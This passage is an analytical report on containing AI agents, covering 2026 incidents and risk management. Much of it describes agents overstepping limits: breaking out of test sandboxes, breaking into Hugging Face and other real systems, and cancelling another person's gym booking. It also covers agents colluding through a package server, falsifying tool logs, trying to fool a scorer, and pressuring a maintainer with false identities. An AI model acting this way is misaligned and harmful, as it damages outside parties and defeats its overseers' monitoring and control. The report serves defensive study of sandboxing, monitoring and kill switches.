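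The servers then did little to contain them. The assistant's container could connect to outside machines and to internal storage that held copies of other code repositories. The platform's container had no limits on outbound traffic and held certificates and details of internal services. It also kept some data between sessions, so one customer might have been able to see what another had left behind.

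The developers had relied on weaker safeguards. The assistant's team had a list of permitted commands, but some could do far more than the team realised. The team also argued that a user who assigned a bug report to the assistant consented to "any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues reject this because the report could contain instructions that the agent would read but a person looking at the page would not see, which would make the user's approval a weak safeguard.

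The existing monitoring also failed, because it was set up to detect outside threats and the malicious activity came from a trusted internal service. Cowork's monitoring problem came from strong isolation, but here the isolation was weak and the attack still raised no alarm. Operators therefore cannot assume that they will be able to see what a less isolated agent is doing.

These tests support layered defence for a different reason than Anthropic's incident does. Cowork's sandbox worked as designed, but data still left it. The two products in the penetration tests had excess access and open networks, which an ordinary, well-configured sandbox would have restricted. The tests are evidence that operators need containment and that experienced developers can omit or misconfigure it, but they provide little evidence of how often a well-built sandbox fails. Two unnamed products also cannot show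 how common such weaknesses are.

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's design as of February 2026. It had many safeguards, including containers for some tools, but the main session ran without a sandbox by default. Permissions were set at several levels, with complicated rules about which took priority. Users could easily permit more than they intended, and an automated audit would not detect this because it has no access to their intentions.

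### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. Only 9 of the 30 had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, and these were mainly tools for developers and agents that operate a web browser. Another 9 had no documented safeguards of any kind against harmful actions. For 7 of the 13 business automation platforms, developers described safeguards that customers could set up but no sandboxing or other containment.

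The researchers did not test the agents, so some of the 9 with documented sandboxes may have weak ones, and some of the other 21 may have good sandboxes that their developers never described. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Customers would often have no basis for comparing these products' containment.

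Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories that Staufer and colleagues checked. This partly explains why so much of the evidence about agents in use comes from Anthropic. Uneven disclosure can also distort comparisons, because a company that publishes its failures may look less safe than one that has the same failures but doesn't publish them.

Anthropic's account is also incomplete, since it can include only failures that somebody found. Outsiders reported the Cowork leak and the three early flaws in Claude Code. A real theft through the same approved domain would have looked like normal traffic, so the absence of known victims is weak evidence that there were none.

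Anthropic's reports on auto mode also do not say how often agents attempt harmful actions, which an operator would need to know to turn the 17% miss rate into an expected number of harmful actions. For illustration, if one action in 10,000 were overeager, then in a million actions the classifier would miss about 17 of the 100 overeager ones and block about 4,000 harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, it would miss about 170.

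In a study of sessions from May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages do not apply to ordinary use, because the study examined only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which could partly explain their higher rate.

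The share of sessions in which a classifier refuses an action does not by itself show how much harm the classifier prevented. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include at least one refusal by the classifier, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of containing a refusal. Estimating the harm prevented at Gusto would require knowing how long its sessions are and how many of the refused actions were dangerous.

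## Incident reports from 2026 and the dispute over their cause

Between April and September 2026, agents run by several AI developers and one government institute attacked outsiders' computer systems. Nearly all were taking cybersecurity tests at the time. The organisations involved have published reports. Some readers blame poor engineering, while others think ordinary isolation can no longer contain models with strong hacking skills.

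### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when two of them caused the incident. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, an internal research model trained to be unusually persistent, did most of the damage. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability, so it relied heavily on containment. The agents worked in isolated containers with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package server that downloaded software libraries for them.

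Containment failed at the package server, which was a permitted channel like the web-shop agent's registry. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the server and reached the internet on 8 July. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used these credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran their own code and copied four private code repositories.

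OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had used the package server as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have. An operator who assessed the sandbox one agent at a time would have underestimated the risk.

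Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, and only secondarily to find answers. Most already had the correct flag but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

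### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report includes a timeline of what its staff noticed and when:

- By 26 May, agents in training runs had reached the internet through the package server. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop.
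- On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package server. The next day, staff found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the flaw they had found and removed a credential that many workloads shared.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.
- On 19 July, an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July.

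OpenAI therefore made the connection 55 days after the first of these internet connections and nine days after the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed signals, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a security advisory firm, points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also blames the models' training, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the report summarises its conclusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

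The outside investigation cannot establish how much the missed warnings were to blame. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and let the company remove non-public information from their text. They did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI is therefore the only source for May and most of June, when an early response would have mattered most.

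The two reports also appear to conflict on how reliable the records are. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of tool use affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The two statements may refer to different records. If they refer to the same ones, an investigator reading these transcripts would sometimes have seen a command the agent had not run.

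### Open connections at one testing company

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Irregular, an outside company, ran the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, so Claude had not escaped from anything. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and did not say where it could look for the flag.

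In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

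The models reacted differently to evidence that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, though it finds the last one somewhat encouraging. It calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

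The earliest incident dates from April, so about three months passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts. The search found four cases, all in environments built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

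Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Reuters (2026) reported that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw to break into another company's systems during a capture-the-flag test, and that Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that the disclosure raised basic questions about Meta's sandboxing, monitoring and process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. A developer that hires a testing company still has to check that the test environment is isolated.

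Johnson's (2026) *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular attributed the incidents to "human oversight" and argued that models need internet access for a full test of their hacking ability. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for such access. The company sells realistic tests, so it has an interest in keeping them possible. If it is right that full tests require internet access, some tests will always have a connection that somebody must configure correctly.

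The trade site ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the environment in a separate incident involving OpenAI. Disclosures from three developers therefore trace back to one supplier. They show that a shared fault can affect several companies at once, but they are weaker evidence of how common such faults are than three unrelated failures would be.

### Internet access left open on purpose

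AISI's own incident, the July exercise in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, had a different cause. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two simulated networks using seven models, and had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of Sol's 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and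 that this depended on alert people, with no technical barrier as a backup.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all runs within about an hour. The alert came from general monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test itself as it ran. Some task instructions were wrong and led agents to conclude that they could not succeed within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since agents sometimes broke the rules even with correct instructions.

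AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, but CoSAI classes this case as a containment failure because the agent reached systems it should not have been able to reach. They use different definitions. AISI had set no limit on internet destinations for this test, so no limit failed, but containment was missing where it was needed. AISI now says that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect it.

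### A gym booking and two briefer accounts

The main case from ordinary use is the gym cancellation that CoSAI uses to illustrate excess authority. The Australian broadcaster ABC, which CoSAI cites, reported that a consumer assistant running on Claude was booking a class for its user when it found that the gym's system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. Without being asked, the assistant tried to cancel the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list, and recorded that the cancellation had gone through.

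Like Hardy's compiler, the agent misused legitimate access, but the gym's system was also at fault because it let any customer's software cancel anyone's booking. The agent's operator could not have fixed that, though it could have required the user's approval for cancellations or limited the agent to bookings in the user's own name.

In September, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a basic network service, and OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Green (2026) mentions this incident and another in which Google's Gemini attacked some websites. Green also notes that outside investigators keep finding more traces of OpenAI's agents on public websites, so the record is probably incomplete.

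### What failed and who noticed

The table leaves out the Google case, because Green mentions it only in passing and does not discuss its cause.

| Case | What failed | Who noticed | How late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July | Unknown flaws in a permitted service | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI found the link after an alert about other activity | Nine days after the break-in began; 55 days after the first internet access listed above |
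| Anthropic, three organisations, from April | Wrong configuration | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
| Meta, disclosed in August | Wrong configuration | Meta disclosed it | Unclear |
| AISI, July | Network access deliberately left open | AISI's security team, through general monitoring | About three days |
| OpenAI, September | A permitted network service; whether through a flaw or a setting is unclear | OpenAI announced it | Unclear |
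| Australian gym booking, August | Authority too broad, and a missing check in the gym's system | The agent's own log recorded it | Unclear |

News coverage often called all of these incidents escapes, but only in the Hugging Face case did agents clearly defeat a limit that was working as designed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also separates the company's own misconfigured tests from AISI's deliberately open one. These incidents had different causes, so they need different fixes. Patching software would not have prevented the AISI incident, nor would a stronger virtual machine have prevented Anthropic's, because its models used a connection that was already open.

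Late detection is more common across the cases than any single cause. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Anthropic might not have found its incidents for months, and it says real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped.

### Why the rates do not carry over

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that figure does not measure how often containment fails. Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests have no internet connection, so the model cannot attack a real company. To find out how often Claude attacks real systems when a connection is open by mistake, Anthropic would have to count only the runs in which one was open, and the rate might then be much higher.

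AISI's figure of 8% of runs (10 of 122) has the opposite problem. It came from a test in which every agent was instructed to hack something and had internet access and no filters. Agents in later runs also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the ten runs were not independent. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Ordinary agents also have safeguards that these agents lacked. After the breach, OpenAI tested how often its models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that adding the instructions and agent software from its products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. In preliminary tests, the model that reviews risky actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI was testing its own products, and it designed the tests after it knew what had gone wrong. Even so, the results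 are a good reason not to apply the incident rates to the web-shop agent, which is upgrading a library and has not been told to attack anything.

The incidents show that a model can find an unknown flaw in a permitted service and use it without any instruction to leave its sandbox, and that agents nobody connected can find one another and cooperate. Both are possible regardless of how often they happen, so operators should account for them when designing a boundary.

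### The argument for better engineering

The chief executive of Coder, which sells software for hosting development environments, argues that talk of escape distracts from badly built sandboxes. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, he writes that the breach "would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox". Much of OpenAI's report supports him. Many workloads shared one credential, the package server had internet access that agents could exploit, and staff let a suspicious run continue.

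Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the server in July without fixing a weeks-old, publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel. Agents later exploited a known kernel flaw to gain control of a machine in OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says this intrusion played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it is evidence of careless maintenance but does not explain the breach.

Coder's chief executive wants a common way to tell good sandboxes from bad ones, and recommends the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a community project published in March 2026 and still under review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers:

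- isolation of the code from its host
- limits on computing resources
- the file boundary
- the network boundary
- credentials
- control over actions
- monitoring

Each layer receives a score for strength.

| Strength | What enforces the limit |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A convention that the program can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program cannot bypass from inside, but that an operator could reconfigure |
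| 3 | The kernel, with no way to undo the limit once it applies |
| 4 | The structure of the sandbox, because the protected thing is not inside it |

For example, the web-shop agent's cloud credential would probably score 0 if it sat in a readable file, and 4 if a proxy outside the sandbox attached it to requests. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an operator can adjust each layer. The project also sets minimum scores for particular threats, and counts data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Operators can combine products and take the best score at each layer.

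Coder's chief executive tried to grade OpenAI's test environment from public statements and mostly could not. He found no description of the file boundary or resource limits. He gave the network boundary a 2, and credentials and control over actions a 0 or 1 each. The credential score is debatable because he based it on the stolen credentials used against Hugging Face, which agents found on the public internet and in Hugging Face's own systems. The credential that OpenAI's workloads shared would better justify a low score.

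This exercise also shows a weakness in the scale. A network boundary that scores 2 meets the project's minimum for preventing data theft, yet the one at OpenAI failed. The scores describe the kind of mechanism that enforces a limit, but not whether it has flaws or a sensible allowlist. Taking the best score at each layer also ignores the possibility that one fault will disable several layers.

Coder's chief executive concedes two other gaps in the scale. It does not cover what happens after containment fails, such as shutting agents down or replacing stolen credentials, and it does not measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. Both mattered at OpenAI. The project has graded 26 products, but nearly all the scores come from documentation rather than testing.

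### CrowdStrike's record of no escapes

The security company CrowdStrike reports in *Secure Agent Harness Execution* that none of the agents it uses for offensive security work has escaped its intended boundary. The company uses seven layers of control, including separate networks, virtual machines, limits enforced by the kernel, checks on commands and tool calls, and limits on time and spending. It assumes that the agent is capable and persistent, and that any one layer may fail.

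CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of runs, the models or the difficulty of the tasks, so its record is hard to interpret. If it had completed 1,000 independent runs without an escape, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per run. At that rate, 10,000 agents would produce about 30 escapes, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. CrowdStrike also says that some layers may be inactive in a given experiment, so its record covers more than one configuration.

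It acknowledges that command checks rely on known patterns, that a flaw in the kernel could defeat the limits on a process, and that reviewers may approve requests without thinking. But its claim that its network layer makes it "impossible" for an agent to send data out is too strong, because the agents still need to reach the service that runs their model. Anthropic's Cowork leak went through a permitted connection of this kind.

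CrowdStrike sells products for securing agents, so a clean record helps it sell them. It also advised OpenAI during the investigation of the breach. It may therefore know more than most outsiders about what went wrong, but it is not a disinterested judge of whether controls like its own would have prevented the breach.

### The argument from capability

Those on the other side point out that good practice assumes a certain kind of attacker. A company patches known flaws, watches for intruders and expects unknown flaws to be rare and expensive to find. OpenAI argues that organisations can no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction or proceed at human speed. It concludes that no single control should be considered fully robust, and that safeguards should be independent enough that an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

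The events of 5 to 8 July are the best evidence for this view. OpenAI found a serious flaw, blocked it, removed the shared credential and reported the flaw to the server's developer, which is roughly what a competent security team does. The day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw, so ordinary patching would not have stopped them.

CoSAI describes further cases. According to Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a system meant to reach only a few services, and it reached the wider internet. The researcher in charge learned of this from an unexpected email. Anthropic says the incident was not a full escape from containment. In August, the openly available model Kimi K3 left a test sandbox to fetch answers from a code-hosting site. Because anyone can run a copy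 of such a model, operators can't count on the company behind it to supervise its use.

In another test that CoSAI cites, some of nine leading models found a gap in a hardened sandbox. Both sides can use this result, because the models found the gap without being told about it, but the kernel's documentation had warned of the underlying mistake for years. Newer models in the test did not find it. CoSAI suggests that safety training may be discouraging this kind of search, and warns that users can remove such training from models they run themselves. Astra's takeover of a hardened AISI network is stronger evidence of capability, although the conditions there favoured the models.

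The developers also have a commercial interest in this argument. Attributing the incidents to unprecedented models advertises those models' abilities, and it is more flattering than admitting that alerts were ignored. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" for the world as well as for itself, which spreads the responsibility. However, most of the evidence against OpenAI, including the warnings it missed, is in its own report.

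### How the two sides answer each other

The engineering side can reply that the flaws mattered only because of where OpenAI had put the package server. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It reached the internet only through the package server. If that server had held a fixed set of libraries and had no internet connection, the same flaws would have been much less useful to the agents. OpenAI removed the server from the environment after the breach.

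The other side can answer that an operator can remove one exception but not all of them, because useful agents need some. The web-shop agent has to download a library to upgrade it, and somebody has to maintain the server that supplies it. Thousands of persistent agents looking for a way around the restrictions may find a weakness in a day that would once have gone unnoticed for years.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different cases. Basic checks would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and a narrower allowlist would have prevented much of what happened at AISI. Preventing the Hugging Face breach would have taken more, because patching had failed and a safer design would have required OpenAI to assume that agents would defeat the package server. Designing for that is still engineering, but to a standard that few operators of ordinary coding agents meet.

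CoSAI's point about authority is separate, because a stronger boundary or a weaker model would not have given the gym assistant the right permissions. Supporters of better engineering can include limits on permissions in their designs. The taxonomy has a layer for control over actions, and CrowdStrike checks the details of tool calls. But someone still has to write the rule for whose bookings an agent may cancel, and isolation grades don't measure whether that rule exists.

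### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would run the same models on the same tasks in several sandboxes. The first would reproduce OpenAI's July design, the second would be the same design with only its known faults fixed, and the third would have no service with outside access. If escapes almost disappeared in the second, ordinary engineering would have been enough to prevent nearly all of them. If they continued there but stopped in the third, the problem would lie in permitted channels. Escapes from the third would support the strongest claims about capability. The researchers would need to report every run, including those without escapes, and run the whole experiment inside a separate, closed network.

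METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. The researchers could then test whether impossible tasks or rewards for cheating in training made the agents look for ways to escape. To judge whether a competent operator should have foreseen the failure, they would also need the sandbox's design and settings, which Coder's chief executive could not find.

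## How organisations describe and accept the risk that remains

Operators have to decide whether to run agents before anyone has done such an experiment, so they cannot calculate how often containment will fail. They can still estimate how much damage a failure would do, limit that damage and decide who will be responsible for it.

### Four ways to respond to a risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), much like NIST, defines residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment, and notes that it can include risks nobody has identified. The unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server were an example. OpenAI's staff could not have listed those flaws in advance, but they could have asked what would happen if agents took over the server, whatever the method.

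An organisation can respond to a risk in four ways. It can reduce the risk, as the web-shop company does when it replaces an administrator's key with a read-only one. It can transfer part of the cost through insurance or a contract, though this doesn't prevent the event. If the shop's customer records leak, an insurer may pay the lawyers, but the records are still public. The organisation can also accept the risk and run the agent anyway, or avoid the risk by not using an agent for that task.

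Most deployments combine several ways of handling the remaining risk. A company might insure against a data breach, accept that some code could leave through the package registry, and keep the agent away from the live customer database. A company that never discusses a risk has also accepted it, but has no record of who did so or why.

### A misleading average

Anthropic divides risk into likelihood and damage, and treats containment as a cap on the damage. It also considers the work a company loses by not deploying a useful agent. Anthropic thinks this consideration now strongly favours adoption wherever a product can be made safe, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells agents. It held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too great.

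Likelihood and damage can be combined into an expected loss, which is an average over many failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a failure of the web-shop agent costs $1,000,000 if nothing contains it. With containment, 95% of failures cost only $20,000, but in the other 5% the boundary fails too and the company loses the full sum. The expected loss per failure is then

0.95 × $20,000 + 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $19,000 + $50,000 = $69,000.

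Containment has reduced the expected loss by 93%. Of the $69,000 that remains, $50,000 comes from the rare boundary failures. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected loss per failure | Largest possible loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No containment | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Containment as described | $69,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Contained failures cost $10,000 instead of $20,000 | $59,500 | $1,000,000 |
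| The boundary fails in 2.5% of cases instead of 5% | $44,500 | $1,000,000 |
| The boundary fails in 10% of cases | $118,000 | $1,000,000 |
| More access raises the full loss to $3,000,000 | $169,000 | $3,000,000 |

The result depends heavily on how often the boundary fails, which is the number operators are least likely to know. In the last row, managers give the agent wider access because it runs in a sandbox. The expected loss more than doubles even though the sandbox works as well as before, so the company loses much of the benefit of containment.

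Each failure costs either $20,000 or $1,000,000, and the average is $69,000. A company with $300,000 in reserve can survive the smaller loss but not the larger one, so the average is a poor guide to whether it should run the agent. If every failure cost exactly $69,000, the average would be the same, but the company could survive four failures in a row.

The company can also draw the wrong conclusion from experience. If failures are independent, there is about a 60% chance that the first ten will all be contained. The average loss in the company's records would then be $20,000, less than a third of the true figure, and its managers might reasonably conclude that the agent was ready for more access.

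### Limiting what one failure can do

The loss that an average hides is close to what OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. If the web-shop agent can delete the customer database in one step, the deletion is its maximum completed effect, however unlikely it is. Several common deployment rules lower the maximum completed effect.

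Starting with low-risk tasks limits the damage while the operator knows least about how the agent behaves. The web-shop company could begin with upgrades in a copy of the project that contains no customer data, though it would get less useful work out of the agent at first. Even two hundred upgrades without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%, and the company would still know little about how the agent would behave with the live database.

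Requiring approval for irreversible actions adds an independent decision before the worst outcomes, but those actions are hard to identify in advance. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount are both within its limits, so it might pay for a renewal, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A rule based only on payment size would miss this.

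Disclosure is even easier to miss because reading a file changes nothing, and a leak can't always be undone. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply controls what the replies contain, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them through another permitted channel. Approval also takes time and attention, and Claude Code's users showed that people who get many requests stop reading them. Operators therefore have to limit approval to a small number of actions.

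Anthropic recommends matching the strength of isolation to how well the user can supervise the agent, which lowers the chance that someone approves a dangerous exception without understanding it. In its view, too much friction for experts is as much a failure as too much trust in people who can't read a shell command. Stronger isolation takes longer to start and gives the agent less to work with, but it can require less of the user's attention. For example, Anthropic publishes a container set-up for Claude Code that lets the agent run unattended, without approval for each action.

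For a developer running thousands of agents, strong isolation can be very expensive. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened its network limits, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these changes took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to research. In August, OpenAI had yet to move many jobs involving Astra to the new environments.

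Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key remains useful. OpenAI recommends issuing each credential for one task and one service, and having the service itself check separately. If the web-shop agent's key expires after an hour, a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. Expiry doesn't help if the agent misuses the key within the hour, and a long job may stop halfway when its key expires. The company also needs a system that issues and revokes keys automatically. OpenAI advises operators to check that revocation stops work already under way, including work the agent has passed to other agents.

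### Noticing a failure and stopping it

Keeping logs where the agent can't alter them lets people notice a failure sooner and see what needs repair, though it doesn't prevent the failure. OpenAI now recommends that its own training runs use write-once storage, which accepts new records but allows no changes to old ones. The logs take up space, and they also need protection because they may contain customer data or secrets.

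A person or program also has to review the records of what agents do. OpenAI began monitoring many more of its internal agents in August 2026, which added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. The company tested the system by replaying records of the Hugging Face breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI's engineers built the system knowing what had happened in July, so it may do less well on a new kind of incident.

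Early detection helps only if someone can stop the agent. In September, when an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. A rehearsal could have revealed both the faulty automatic stop and the staff's confusion.

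OpenAI has since built a central service called Control Room. Before a research job gets any output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that once someone decides to end a job, the model can keep producing output for it for at most 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request, so OpenAI has accepted that a fault could halt all the research that depends on it.

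Stopping the model doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A program the agent started may keep running, and other people may already have downloaded a package it published. A useful rehearsal at the web-shop company would therefore include revoking the cloud credential, ending every process in the sandbox and restoring the database from a backup. The rehearsal takes staff time and interrupts work, but a company can't be sure it can restore a backup until it has done so.

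### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns part of this advice into a test that a designer can apply before building an agent. Meta names three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate with the outside. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these within a session. If it needs all three, it should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

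The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers damage, such as an injected instruction to wipe a database. Meta illustrates the rule with three invented agents. The drawbacks in the last column follow from the limits Meta describes.

| Agent | Property that Meta limits | How | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel assistant for the public | Changing things or communicating | A person confirms bookings and payments; the agent visits only web addresses supplied by trusted sources | Interruptions for the user |
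| Web research assistant | Access to private data | The browser runs in a sandbox with no logged-in accounts | The agent can't use the user's subscriptions or files |
| Coding agent on a company's internal systems | Untrustworthy inputs | A filter admits only material from trusted authors | The agent can't freely consult outside documentation |

The web-shop agent has all three properties, so Meta's rule would require a person to supervise it. Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, an agent could first use the internet without access to internal systems, then gain that access when its communication is permanently switched off. This would only partly protect the web-shop agent, because the README would still be in its message list after the change. An injected instruction could no longer send out the credential, but it could still damage anything the agent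 could write to.

Meta claims that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks. The claim is fair if software outside the model keeps the agent from having the missing property, but less convincing if that depends only on a person refusing, since Meta mentions users who confirm a warning without reading it. Meta also says that the rule does not address agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

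These rules can still leave a worst case that the operator can't tolerate. For the company with $300,000 in reserve, a one-in-twenty chance that any given failure will cost $1,000,000 may be a good reason not to give an agent that kind of access at all. The company would then lose the agent's help with that work, and might fall behind a competitor that takes the risk.

### Who accepts the risk

Someone with the power to refuse should make that decision. Security teams call this person the risk owner. At the web-shop company it should probably be the head of engineering or someone more senior, because the developer who wants the upgrade finished has little reason to refuse and couldn't pay for a $1,000,000 mistake. US federal agencies already do this for ordinary computer systems. A senior official has to authorise a system before it runs and, under NIST's definition, explicitly accepts the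 risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation.

The owner also needs a document to sign. OpenAI advises companies to record the agent's authorised task, the inputs that could influence the agent, the authority it has, the people accountable for serious effects, and the changes that would trigger a new review. The list of changes is easy to neglect, and it should include redesigns by a supplier, such as Anthropic's redesign of Cowork.

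Responsibility is harder to assign when a supplier runs the agent. OpenAI says the supplier is then mostly responsible for securing the service and keeping customers isolated from one another, while the customer decides what data and authority the agent gets. It adds that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". This gives customers a good reason to be careful, but it is also convenient for suppliers.

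The EU AI Act sets a legal test for accepting the risk that remains in systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 9, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must then be "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk and leaves the first judgement to the provider.

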